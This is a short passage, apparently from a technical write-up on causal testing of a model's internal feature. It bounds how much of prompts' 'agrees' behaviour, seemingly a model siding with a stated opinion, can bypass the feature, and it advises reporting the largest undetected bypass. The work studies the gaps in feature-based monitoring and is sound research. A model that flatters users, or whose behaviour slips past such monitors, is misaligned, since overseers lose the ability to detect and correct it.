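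In table B's actual answers, only 10% of prompts are "off, agrees" without the opinion, so at most 10 points can be hidden there. The net direct effect among prompts where the feature stays off is therefore between 8% and 18% of all prompts. A more tentative opinion that turns the feature on less often could narrow this range, but it might also weaken the bypass. Holding the feature at one value with and without the opinion would reveal any net direct effect at that value, given enough data and a sound intervention. When the test finds no violation, researchers should report the largest bypass it could have missed.
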